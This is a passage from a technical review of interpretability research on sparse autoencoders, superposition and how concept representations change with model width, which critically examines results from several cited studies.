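In the parent and child example, suppose the inner dictionary contains only the parent's latent and the full dictionary contains both. With separate latents, the inner reconstruction misses the child whenever both concepts are present, which gives an average squared error of 0.2. With absorption, the parent's latent is inactive on those inputs and the inner reconstruction misses both concepts, so the error is 0.4. Absorption still lowers the unweighted sparsity penalty by 0.2, but it now raises the reconstruction error by 0.2. It therefore reduces the total loss only if the penalty has a weight above one, whereas the weight in the four-concept experiment was 0.00003.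 Matryoshka SAEs often limit the average number of active latents instead of using a penalty, but the trade-off is the same, because switching off the parent's latent lets another latent be active and worsens the inner reconstruction.

However, the inner dictionary is itself a small SAE, so hedging can lower its error. With one latent, it can halve its error from 0.2 to 0.1 by mixing some of the child into the parent's direction, as in the earlier calculation. Nested training can therefore reduce absorption but increase hedging. Chanin and colleagues used their analysis of hedging to propose a modified Matryoshka SAE.

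In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations somewhat less accurately than the best other types but did better on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing and both removal tests at the usual levels of sparsity. Their advantage in spurious correlation removal did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because a smaller network represents the tested concepts, such as professions, less robustly.

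A serious objection is that the hierarchy comes from the researcher, not the network. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes fixing the nested sizes before training or drawing them at random for each batch. Random sizes avoid fixed boundaries between levels, but the early latents still have to reconstruct the input without the later ones. *Position* (2025) describes the objective as designed to encourage general concepts in the inner dictionaries. Finding general concepts there is therefore not evidence that the network arranges its concepts in levels.

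The order need not match a logical hierarchy either. The inner latents are the ones that reduce squared error most, which favours frequent, strongly active concepts. A narrow concept that occurs in half of all inputs could come before a broad, rare one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that another training run or sparsity level may not produce the same useful latents.

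Despite this objection, nested dictionaries are still useful to someone who needs a reliable detector for a general concept, because they keep that concept's latent active. This benefit doesn't depend on how the network itself is organised. Showing that the network is hierarchical requires other evidence, such as interventions on the parent and the child.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

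A latent that appears only in the larger of two dictionaries may represent something the smaller one missed, or only part of something the smaller one already captured. Leask and colleagues devised a test to distinguish these cases. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, and varied only the dictionary size. The table shows five of them.

| Latents | Average active latents | Squared error | Predictive performance kept |
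|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.915 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.955 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.971 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.978 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.980 |

Their method, stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one without retraining either. If the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, the reconstruction improves. If the smaller SAE already represents that information, the reconstruction includes it twice and gets worse. In that case, the researchers can replace the smaller SAE's similar latents with the larger SAE's versions.

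Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classified the larger SAE's latents by their decoder directions. They called a latent novel if its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. Adding novel latents mostly improved the smaller SAE, while adding reconstruction latents mostly made it worse.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One was active on the phrase "make sure" and had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its nearest counterparts. The smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent was active than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The other novel latents showed a similar pattern on average.

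The 657 latents are 43 percent of the dictionary. Between SAEs of the same size, only about 6 percent of latents fell below the threshold, so variation between training runs can't explain most of the novel latents. Adding all the novel latents to the smallest SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10 percent. The second-smallest SAE's error was 18 percent lower than the smallest's, so new information accounts for roughly half the improvement. Much of the rest presumably comes from finer versions of latents that the smaller dictionary already had.

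Swapping reconstruction latents almost always reduced the number of active latents, as expected if the larger SAE split and combined latents to make its descriptions sparser. Leask and colleagues added novel latents and then swapped the others, moving step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 while reconstruction improved on average. When they repeated the procedure with two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the best threshold changed to 0.4. The share of latents counted as novel therefore depends on a cutoff that researchers must set separately for each network.

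### Taking latents apart

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a network's activations. It described each of a large SAE's 49,152 decoder directions using about four of its 2,304 meta-latents.

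A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent out of five in 73 percent of 1,000 cases, compared with 20 percent by guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, and replacing them with the most similar directions from such an SAE made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate. Many latents in the large dictionary thus seem to be partly combinations of what smaller dictionaries represent separately.

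The decomposition is only partial, since the meta-SAE explained just 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions. Some of the remainder is probably error, but some may be specific to each latent. If Einstein's direction were only the sum of "scientist", "German" and "famous", it could not distinguish Einstein from Max Planck. The network may therefore have its own direction for Einstein that lies near the directions for those more general concepts. Decomposing the dictionary can't show whether later layers use the parts, the whole or both.

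Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible concepts, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task. They offer no rule for choosing it, and in their own detection tests the best size varied from one dataset to another. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

### A decomposition that stops growing

Allowing a decomposition more components does not necessarily make it use more. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a network's weights instead of its activations. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of components, each of which reads the layer's input along one direction and writes to its output along another. A second network estimates which components are necessary for each token.

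Training then removes the unnecessary components, fully or partly, in many combinations, and penalises any change in the network's output. Some combinations are random, and others are chosen to change the output as much as possible. This penalises splitting. Suppose training replaced one component with ten specialised near-copies, each strong enough to do the whole job. On a given token, nine of them would count as unnecessary, but training would often leave several of the nine on. The copies' combined output would then be several times too large. Ordinary SAE training doesn't penalise splitting in this way, because inactive latents are always off.

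Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They varied the number of components allowed from half to four times the 38,912 in their main decomposition. The number of live components, those active at least once in a million tokens, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and accuracy and sparsity barely changed. For comparison, they trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. When they enlarged the transcoders' dictionaries from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion.

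To check that the transcoders were splitting concepts, the researchers matched directions between dictionaries, counting a cosine above 0.5 as a match. In the smaller single-layer transcoders, 57.0 percent of live latents had more than one match in the larger ones. Between the smallest and largest weight decompositions, the figure was 2.7 percent. This gap probably exaggerates the difference in splitting, because components from different weight decompositions were generally not very similar, which made even one match less likely.

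Although the count stays flat, the method finds different components when it is run with different random seeds. The average cosine between a component's direction and its closest match in another run was 0.48 for writing and 0.52 for reading. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81. Those trained to preserve the network's final output, as the weight decomposition is, reached only 0.35 to 0.44. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, since a network may have many equally good decompositions.

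The figure of 6,500 to 7,000 depends on how researchers train and count components, so it is not an estimate of the number of concepts. The main decomposition of the same network had about 10,000 live components by a slightly different criterion. The decomposition is also imperfect. Removing unnecessary components at random raised the network's prediction error from 2.71 to 2.84. The components may also miss rare computations that extra capacity failed to capture, in which case the plateau partly reflects the training method. Bushnaq and colleagues report similar behaviour in toy models and another small language model, but nobody yet knows whether it holds in large ones.

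### Choosing dictionary sizes to compare networks

A larger dictionary can show that a smaller one was incomplete, as it did with the "make sure" latent, but not that the network has separated its concepts better. Overlaps between latents can come from splitting, combination or absorption.

This makes it hard to compare a small network with a large one using SAEs. If both SAEs have the same number of latents, the large network's may show more hedging if that network represents more concepts. Increasing the number of latents in proportion to network width may instead cause more splitting and absorption in the large network's SAE. Nobody knows how the number of concepts grows with width, so either choice could bias the comparison. It is safer to fit SAEs of several sizes to each network and check whether the difference between the networks persists at every size. Estimating directions from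 the same labelled concepts in both networks avoids the choice of dictionary size, but covers far fewer concepts.

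## Do concept directions overlap less in wider models?

Concept directions typically overlap less in wider layers, but so do random directions, whose squared overlap averages one divided by the width. Lower overlap is therefore evidence that larger networks separate concepts better only if the drop is larger than the extra width alone would produce. The broadest measurements cover the vectors that language models assign to tokens, and their overlap falls roughly as it would for random directions. The few measurements inside layers are harder to interpret.

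### A toy model with adjustable superposition

A language model's loss, the average prediction error that training minimises, falls smoothly as the model grows. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that overlap between concept directions explains much of this fall. They began with a variant of Elhage and colleagues' toy network in which concept i is active with probability pᵢ, and some concepts are more frequent than others. An active concept has a value between 0 and 2, and in most experiments one concept is active on average. The larger networks had to reconstruct 10,240 concepts using between 8 and 1,024 dimensions, and the smaller ones 1,000 concepts using between 10 and 100.

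Liu and colleagues controlled superposition by varying weight decay. Ordinary weight decay penalizes the length of each concept direction, so a direction survives only if representing the concept reduces the loss by more than the penalty. Negative weight decay pushes the length of every direction towards one. Using both let them compare networks that drop most concepts with networks that represent them all, without changing the data.

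With moderate positive weight decay, the network represents roughly the m most frequent concepts and drops the rest. This is the weak regime. Nearly all of the loss comes from dropped concepts:

loss ≈ 4/3 × (the sum of pᵢ over the dropped concepts),

where 4/3 is the average squared value of an active concept. How quickly the loss falls with width then depends on the frequencies. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above one, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α − 1). For α = 1.2 and a very large number of concepts, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13 percent. When frequencies declined exponentially or linearly with rank, the loss did not follow a power law at all.

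With negative weight decay, the network represents every concept, and the loss comes from interference. The squared error is proportional to the squared overlaps, which average about 1/m when many directions spread evenly through m dimensions. The bias and the ReLU reduce this error without changing how it scales with width, so the loss in this strong regime should also fall as 1/m. The experimental results were consistent with this prediction. The fitted exponent was 1.01 for exponentially declining frequencies, 1.0 for a power law and 0.89 for a linear decline, so doubling the width roughly halved the loss in each case.

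Networks with strong superposition had a lower loss than equally wide networks with weak superposition, so more overlap at a given width can accompany better performance.

Directions for frequent concepts overlapped less than those for rare ones. The directions fell into two groups, one with lengths slightly above 1 and the other with lengths slightly below 1. The longer directions represented the most frequent concepts, and their mean squared overlap was close to the Welch bound. There were up to about m²/2 of them, roughly the largest number of directions in m dimensions that can all overlap equally. The shorter directions represented rarer concepts and had mean squared overlaps above 1/m. In some networks, these overlaps were close to 1 and hardly fell as width increased.

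If frequencies declined very steeply, with α above about 1.5, the loss fell faster than 1/m, with an exponent of about 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues attribute this to the concepts beyond the m²/2 most frequent, whose total frequency falls at that rate. They found this relationship by experiment and did not prove it.

### The output matrices of four model families

To test the theory on language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a concept. Each row of a model's output matrix is one token's unembedding, and the model multiplies these rows with its final activation to predict the next token. Liu and colleagues scaled every row to length one and computed the overlap between every pair of rows. They did this for models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

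The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. Liu and colleagues call the data "quite noisy" and did not fit a line to them. They found that no token's row had shrunk to zero, which they take as a sign of strong superposition. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to one, and for α = 1 the toy model predicts a loss proportional to 1/m.

They then measured the models' losses on four collections of text and fitted the formula

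loss = C/m^a + constant,

with the same C and a for all models and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of family and text collection. The constant allows for the part of the loss that no amount of width would remove, such as the real uncertainty about which word comes next. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of one, though more than two error margins below it. For the Chinchilla models, Liu and colleagues inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results.

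### What the 1/m trend leaves open

Random rows would follow the same trend, so the overlap result doesn't show that training separates tokens better in larger models. Training also had little room to reduce the mean squared overlap below chance. With 50,000 tokens, the lowest possible value is 1.5 percent below the random average at width 768 and 8 percent below it at width 4,096. Liu and colleagues compared trained directions with random ones only in the toy model, where the overlaps of frequent concepts were usually more even than those of random directions.

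Trained rows could easily overlap more than random vectors, however, so a mean squared overlap close to 1/m is not trivial. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) reports that in almost all models, most of the cosines between input token vectors are positive. An average cosine of 0.1 would make the mean squared overlap at least 0.01, about ten times the random value at width 1,024. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, so a shared component that makes these cosines positive could also affect its output rows and may explain some of the noise in the data.

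Tokens are also an awkward substitute for concepts. A wider model may well represent more concepts, which could offset the benefit of its extra width. The test would miss this because the vocabulary fixes the number of tokens. Tokens such as "cat" and "cats" also share several concepts, so their rows should overlap however wide the model is.

Another difficulty is that the rows of the output matrix read concepts, and a language model need not write a concept along the direction that reads it. Garg and colleagues prove that the reading and writing vectors can be almost orthogonal if their lengths are unrestricted. Overlaps between output rows may therefore differ from overlaps between the directions in which earlier layers write. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that these measurements support an interpretation of the output matrix but do not identify what drives the loss in the rest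 of the network.

The loss exponent has other possible explanations, because wider models usually have more layers and many more parameters. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grows as m^2.52, and the part of the loss that depends on model size falls as the number of parameters to the power −0.35. This part of the loss therefore falls as m^−0.88, whatever the reason larger models do better. Liu and colleagues suggest that width and depth each contribute part of the loss, and that these parts shrink at similar rates because designers increase width and depth together. A more direct test would be to train models that differ only in width and check whether their losses follow their overlaps.

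### How edits to one fact affect others

An earlier study, *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024), examined activations inside the network and reported that larger models keep facts more separate. It investigated why editing many facts in a language model eventually ruins the model. The editing methods it covered change a weight matrix in an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token's activation separately. The MLP computes an inner activation, which this matrix turns into the MLP's output. An edit changes the matrix so that the inner activation for one subject, such as a person, produces a different output.

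The same edit also changes the output for other subjects. If the edited subject has inner activation a and another has inner activation b, the second receives the change multiplied by

p(a, b) = (aᵀC⁻¹b)/(aᵀC⁻¹a),

where C is the sum of the products aaᵀ over a large set of activations. Multiplying by C⁻¹ has the same effect as whitening both activations before taking their dot product. A value of zero means that the edit leaves the other subject alone, and a value of one means that it carries over in full. Whitening makes even unrelated vectors look nearly orthogonal, as an earlier section described, but here the formula for the edit requires it. The coefficient thus describes a specific side effect, which a cosine chosen only by convention would not.

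Hu and colleagues took 128 subjects from CounterFact, a dataset of facts for testing model edits, and computed p for every pair in every layer. Most values were close to zero, but a few were large. They summarised each distribution by its kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and one with a sharp peak and long tails has a higher value. Across eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, kurtosis tended to rise with model size within each family. They interpret this as weaker superposition in larger models.

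But kurtosis measures how concentrated overlap is in a few pairs, not how much overlap there is. Suppose 1 percent of pairs have an overlap of 0.4 or −0.4, in equal numbers, and the rest have none. The kurtosis is 100. If a larger model halved every overlap, the kurtosis would still be 100, because multiplying every overlap by the same factor doesn't change it. If the model instead halved the share of pairs that overlap but kept the overlaps the same size, the kurtosis would double to 200. The rise therefore suggests that overlap is concentrated in a smaller share of pairs. Width alone would not produce the rise, since the overlaps of random directions have a kurtosis of just under 3 in any wide layer.

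The distributions are more direct evidence of smaller overlaps. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the values clustered more tightly around zero as the models grew. But the inner activation also grows, from 3,072 numbers in GPT-2 Small to 16,384 in GPT-J, which would reduce the typical overlap of random directions from 0.018 to 0.008. Hu and colleagues did not compare their values with this baseline.

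The two Llama-2 models had lower kurtosis than smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models, so architecture or training data must matter as well as size. Within a model, kurtosis was higher in early layers than in late ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that early layers represent grammatical concepts that are often active, while late layers represent rarer concepts related to meaning, which leads to more superposition in late layers.

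Some pairs overlapped almost completely at every size. In the first layer of all four models, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had a coefficient above 0.95, and in GPT-J it was 1.00. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also reached 1.00 in GPT-J. Hu and colleagues attribute such cases to related knowledge, but the spelling of the names may be a better explanation. Editing methods of this kind usually take the activation at the last token of a name, and GPT-J's first MLP receives no information about earlier tokens. Two names that end in the same token would then have identical activations, which would explain the values of 1.00. If so, the overlap in the first layer is weak evidence of how the model stores knowledge, and making the model wider would not remove it.

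### Overlap inside layers of different widths

A later study, *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), includes the comparison with chance that Hu and colleagues left out. It examines three Pythia models and three OPT models trained on BabyLM, a small collection of text similar to what children encounter. The three models in each family have widths of 768, 1,024 and 2,048.

The researchers chose 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. They averaged the activations for each word in each class and split each average into four parts:

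average activation = overall mean + word part + class part + remainder.

For "walk" as a verb, the word part is what the noun and the verb "walk" share, the class part is what verbs share, and the remainder is specific to "walk" as a verb. The overlap between words and classes is the fraction of the word parts' squared length that lies along the class direction. For a random class direction, this fraction averages 1/m.

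The table shows the overlap in the deepest layer of the BabyLM models.

| Width | Measured overlap | Overlap expected by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.0052 | 0.0013 | 4.0 |
| 1,024 | 0.0056 | 0.0010 | 5.7 |
| 2,048 | 0.0035 | 0.0005 | 7.2 |

The overlap was tiny at every width, and removing the class direction left more than 99 percent of the word parts intact. The overlap fell by a third from the narrowest model to the widest, while the overlap expected by chance fell by almost two thirds. Across all six models and both kinds of class, the overlap was 3.9 to 13.0 times the chance level, and this ratio grew with width. The remainders overlapped much more with the other parts, with between 7 and 24 percent of their squared length lying in the space that the word and class parts span. This share was also further above chance in wider models.

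Houghton and colleagues found the opposite in small ReLU networks they trained on an artificial language, where the overlap between words and classes fell relative to chance as the width grew from 8 to 256. They suggest that a wider language model uses its extra dimensions to represent more of the language, whereas the small networks had a fixed set of concepts to learn and could only spread them out.

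That explanation is plausible, but the results would look similar if the activations didn't use all the available dimensions. Random directions in a space of 286 dimensions would have an overlap of 0.0035. Houghton and colleagues divided each dimension by its standard deviation to keep a few extreme dimensions from dominating, but this doesn't remove correlations between dimensions. If these correlations confine most of the variation to a few hundred dimensions, even unrelated concepts will overlap more than random directions in the full space.

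An untrained network of the same design would be a useful second baseline, because its concept directions also differ from random vectors. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) includes this comparison for vision models. Directions for different concepts had an average similarity of 0.09 to 0.12 in trained networks and 0.32 in a randomly initialised one. Trained directions can therefore overlap more than random vectors but much less than directions in an untrained network. Repeating this comparison at several widths would show whether training reduces overlap more in wider networks.

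Some overlap probably comes from the concepts themselves. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compares the directions of 1,036 concepts in three language models, including Qwen3-8B, and finds that families of related concepts have similar average cosines in all three. Even randomly chosen sets of concepts had an average cosine of about 0.07. At Qwen3-8B's width of 4,096, that implies a mean squared overlap at least 20 times the chance level. Part of this overlap may come from estimating all the directions with similar stories, but overlap from real relations between concepts would also persist at any width.

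Public collections of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer many more directions, but comparing them across networks is risky. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports the cosine between each latent's encoder and decoder vectors in two collections. The cosine averages about 0.8 in most layers of Gemma-2-9B and is much lower throughout Llama-3.1-8B. These networks are similar in width, so the gap must have another cause, possibly how researchers trained the SAEs. Readers could easily mistake a similar gap between a small and a large network for an effect of width.

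### Input and output codes in Pythia

*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) uses "entanglement" for the relation between a model's input and output matrices. It calls the input matrix a reading code and the output matrix a writing code, by analogy with the partly separate brain systems for reading and writing. Some models use one matrix for both purposes, but Pythia models learn two, and the paper examines how similar they are.

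The entanglement index averages four measures of similarity between two matrices. One compares the overall arrangement of the tokens, two measure how well one matrix can be rotated onto the other, and the fourth compares each token's nearest neighbours in the two matrices. The index is zero for two independently initialised matrices and one for identical matrices. In six Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.35. Its rank correlation with model size was 0.37 (p = 0.49).

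Saldaña Ulloa describes this as a flat, underpowered null result. With six models, a rank correlation has to be about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so only an almost perfectly steady trend would have reached significance. The result is compatible with no effect of size and with a moderate effect in either direction.

Even a clear trend would not have shown whether concepts overlap less in larger models, because the index measures only how similarly two matrices arrange the same tokens. Two identical matrices score 1 whether their rows are orthogonal or nearly parallel, so larger models could separate tokens much better in both matrices without changing the index. The similarity also varied during training. On one of the four measures, it rose from 0.015 to 0.494 in the 160-million-parameter model and then fell to 0.210. Models of different sizes may go through these stages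 at different speeds, which would make them even harder to compare.

### More layers and more concepts

Larger models also have more layers, which add no room for concepts within any one layer. A deeper network might overlap concepts less if it spreads its computation across layers and discards each concept after using it, or more if it computes additional concepts and keeps them for later layers. Liu and colleagues note that models seem to grow from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters mainly by adding layers, so a trend with width may be of little use for predicting overlap in the largest models.

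Differences in depth also make it unclear which layers to compare. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates how many SAE latents each layer of Pythia-70M effectively uses, giving less weight to those that are rarely active. The number rises in the early layers, falls in the middle and rises again before a final decline. The third layers of a small and a large model could therefore differ only because they fall at different points in such a pattern.

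How a network uses extra width depends on whether it has more concepts to add. *Emergent phases of superposition*, a follow-up to the work of Liu and colleagues, shows this in toy networks with 10,000 equally frequent concepts, 50 of them active on average. As width increased, the number of represented concepts per dimension rose until the network represented all 10,000. This happens at a critical width of order k log(d/k), where d is the total number of concepts and k is the average number active. Beyond it, further width left more dimensions per concept.

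The loss fell roughly as 1/m only above the critical width. Below it, the loss fell slowly and came mostly from dropped concepts. By this account, a loss exponent near one would suggest that language models already represent most of the concepts that matter for prediction. But that inference is weak because depth and parameter count also affect the exponent. The transition also comes at a greater width when some concepts are rarer than others.

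Neurons provide indirect evidence that larger models represent more concepts. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons that recur in independently trained models. They counted two neurons as a match if, over about 10 million tokens, each was the other's most strongly correlated neuron in the opposite model. In language models with up to 30 billion parameters, the number of matches grew as the number of neurons to the power 0.5 to 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, and the share of neurons that match falls by about 60 percent. Untrained networks had few matches and no consistent trend.

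The matched neurons responded to narrower sets of inputs in larger models, while the growing group of unmatched neurons stayed more mixed. Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which the most important concepts have nearly dedicated neurons and many other concepts share neurons. The explanation assumes that the number of concepts grows at least as fast as the number of neurons, so it isn't evidence for that assumption. The earlier example of rotated directions showed that mixed neurons aren't direct evidence of overlapping directions either.

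If larger models add concepts by making finer distinctions, the typical overlap can fall while some concepts become harder to tell apart. Suppose a layer of width 1,024 represents 10,000 concepts along random directions. A second layer, of width 2,048, replaces each concept with two finer ones that overlap by 0.8, as two breeds of dog might. The mean squared overlap falls from 0.00098 to 0.00052, nearly the halving that the extra width alone would produce, because almost all pairs are still unrelated. But the average overlap between a concept and its nearest neighbour rises from about 0.13 to 0.8. A mean over all pairs would largely miss this increase.

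## Do larger models handle concepts more independently?

Larger models seem to use some concepts more separately, but the evidence is limited. Concept directions typically overlap less in wider models, but the angle between two directions doesn't show whether later layers use the concepts separately. More direct evidence comes from studies that swap a concept inside the network, measure how distinct the network's activations are for different inputs, or test the network on new combinations of concepts. Few of these studies vary only the network's size.

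### Two-step recall in two Gemma models

Naming the capital of the country Oshawa is in requires two facts, that Oshawa is in Canada and that Canada's capital is Ottawa. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model represents the intermediate country separately from the rest of the task. The prompts contain only examples, such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," and never mention the country. The clue can be a city, a university or a landmark, and the answer can be a capital or an international calling code.

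The main method is activation patching, which swaps activations between prompts, as RAVEL does. Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of Florence's country, and a second asks for the calling code of Oshawa's country. The researchers copy the outputs of a few attention heads from the second prompt into the first. If the heads carry the finished answer, the model should favour Canada's calling code. If they carry only the country, the model should favour Ottawa, which is the answer to neither prompt.

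In Gemma-2-27B, one pair of attention heads in layer 24 had an especially strong effect. When its output was copied from prompts about universities and calling codes into prompts about cities and capitals, the capital of the first prompt's country ranked among the model's ten most likely answers at least 73 percent of the time, and first more than 40 percent of the time. Without this patching, it usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands. In four other combinations that also ended in a capital, it ranked in the top ten between 59 and 69 percent of the time, although two of these experiments also patched a second pair of heads.

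When the prompt asked for calling codes, the model gave almost no probability to capitals, so the heads were probably not passing on the capital itself. Other heads, mostly in deeper layers, responded to the kind of answer required and barely to the country. So the model seems to identify the country and the kind of answer in separate places before combining them.

The model could represent countries separately without relying much on that representation to answer. With two examples in the prompt, the layer-24 heads already distinguished countries to some extent, but patching them had little effect on the answer. With 20 examples, the heads distinguished countries better and patching them had a strong effect.

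Gemma-2-2B, with two billion parameters, has a weaker version of this mechanism. In the one patching experiment on this model, the most effective heads had much less influence on the answer, and their activations grouped less cleanly by country. The model also often answered incorrectly, even with 20 examples. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Clue | Capital | Calling code |
|---|---|---|
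| City | 71.7 | 47.5 |
| University | 25.8 | 57.5 |
| Landmark | 66.7 | 23.3 |

The researchers conjecture that larger models have more specialised components for processing concepts. Two models are too few to establish this trend, and these two also differ in how they were trained. According to Google's 2024 technical report on Gemma 2, the larger model was trained on 13 trillion tokens and the smaller one on 2 trillion, and the smaller one was trained to imitate the predictions of a larger model.

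The small model's missing knowledge could also explain part of the difference between the models. If the small model places a university in the wrong country, patching transfers the wrong country, even if the model represents countries separately from the kind of answer required. The mechanism also grew stronger within the 27-billion-parameter model as more examples made the model more accurate. A fair comparison would therefore need prompts that both models answer correctly.

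In steering experiments by Mueller and colleagues, selectivity was higher in Gemma-2-2B than in the much smaller Pythia-70M in only two of six comparisons, so these results don't suggest that larger models have a general advantage either.

### Tokens and their contexts

Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, compares many more sizes by measuring how separately a model represents different tokens, pairs of tokens (bigrams) and triples (trigrams). The measure, disentanglement, asks how much less spread out the activations are once the label is known:

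(H(all activations) − the average of H(activations with one label)) / H(labels).

H is entropy, which is higher when something is spread more evenly over the possibilities. The average weights each label by its frequency. Disentanglement is zero if the activations for every label cover the same region, and one if each label has its own region.

To estimate the entropy of a set of activations, Conklin scales each activation to length one and measures its similarity to 50 random points on a sphere. Conklin then uses a nonlinear function to turn these similarities into probabilities and averages them over the whole set. To compare models of different widths, the method divides each activation into blocks of 32 dimensions and averages the results.

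Among Pythia models ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the larger ones separated bigrams and trigrams better on 256,000 Wikipedia sentences. In the larger models, context also accounted for a greater share of the activations' entropy, and the token itself for a smaller share. All Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order, so differences in data can't explain the trend, but the larger models generally have both wider layers and more of them.

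To distinguish the effects of width and depth, Conklin used two series of BERT models, an older family of language models. One series had 12 layers and widths from 128 to 768. The other had a width of 768 and between 2 and 12 layers. Greater width improved the separation of bigrams and trigrams, while greater depth had no clear effect on it. Increasing either width or depth made individual tokens less separate.

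The decline for tokens may partly reflect the method. A wider model can spread the same information over more blocks, leaving less in each. This would also lower the scores for bigrams and trigrams, so their rise is less likely to be an artifact of the method. A token's activations also have to spread out to reflect its context, so lower token disentanglement is not necessarily a defect.

However, a model can separate bigrams without representing their concepts independently. If a model gave "red car", "red wine" and every other pair its own unrelated direction, its bigram disentanglement would be perfect, but it would have no common direction for "red" that a researcher could change while leaving the noun alone. A model that composed each pair from separate directions for the adjective and the noun could score just as well. The trend with width therefore suggests that wider models distinguish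 contexts better, but it doesn't show how.

Training had a similar effect to width. In five BERT models that Conklin followed over two million training steps, token disentanglement rose at first, then fell as bigram and trigram disentanglement increased. Someone comparing a small model with a larger one trained for longer could easily mistake this change for an effect of size.

Models that separated concepts better did not reliably perform better. Among 25 BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights, disentanglement of context had a correlation of 0.16 with later accuracy at judging whether a sentence answers a question (p = 0.07) and −0.20 with later accuracy at classifying sentiment (p = 0.03).

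### Which concepts does training act on?

Decoding a concept reveals that the information is present, but not whether training is still changing how the model represents it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, study this with a measure called Concept Energy. They first train a probe and take the direction or subspace it uses to read a concept. They then calculate the gradient of the model's loss, which indicates how small changes in the activation would change its prediction error, and measure how much of the gradient lies in that subspace:

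log₂(share of the squared gradient in the subspace / share expected in a random subspace of the same size).

Concept Energy is this value minus the value for a control probe, which is trained on labels assigned to each word at random. For example, a random direction in a layer of width 2,048 would hold about 0.05 percent of the squared gradient. If a concept's direction holds 0.4 percent, its value is about 3. If the control's value is 2, the Concept Energy is about 1.

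Wang and colleagues tracked 12 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of named entity, through 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. From step 64 onwards, Concept Energy was positive in 87 percent of measurements in the smaller model and 90 percent in the larger. Its first clear peak came before the steepest improvement in decoding for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. But when the timing of energy is instead defined as the point at which half of the total positive energy has accumulated, energy came first for only four concepts in each model.

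These figures are not evidence that the larger model separates concepts better. Concept Energy compares each concept with the loss, not with other concepts, so two concepts that shared a direction could both score highly. The two models were trained on the same data, but the larger one is wider and has fewer layers, so even a clear difference would be hard to attribute to size alone. Wang and colleagues also caution that the measure does not establish whether the model relies on a concept.

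In Pythia-410M, a probe's accuracy at decoding whether the next verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around training step 300, while the model's preference for grammatical sentences improved fastest around step 1,400. A probe can therefore detect a concept well before the model's behaviour reflects it, so better decoding in a larger model does not necessarily mean that the model uses the concept more independently.

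### Individual neurons in larger models

Earlier work on scale often looked for concepts in single neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes limited to a few neurons to detect more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On average, larger models represented a concept with fewer neurons, but many concepts showed no clear change. Some acquired dedicated neurons as models grew, and others split into finer concepts. The models were all trained on the same data, but their width and depth varied together.

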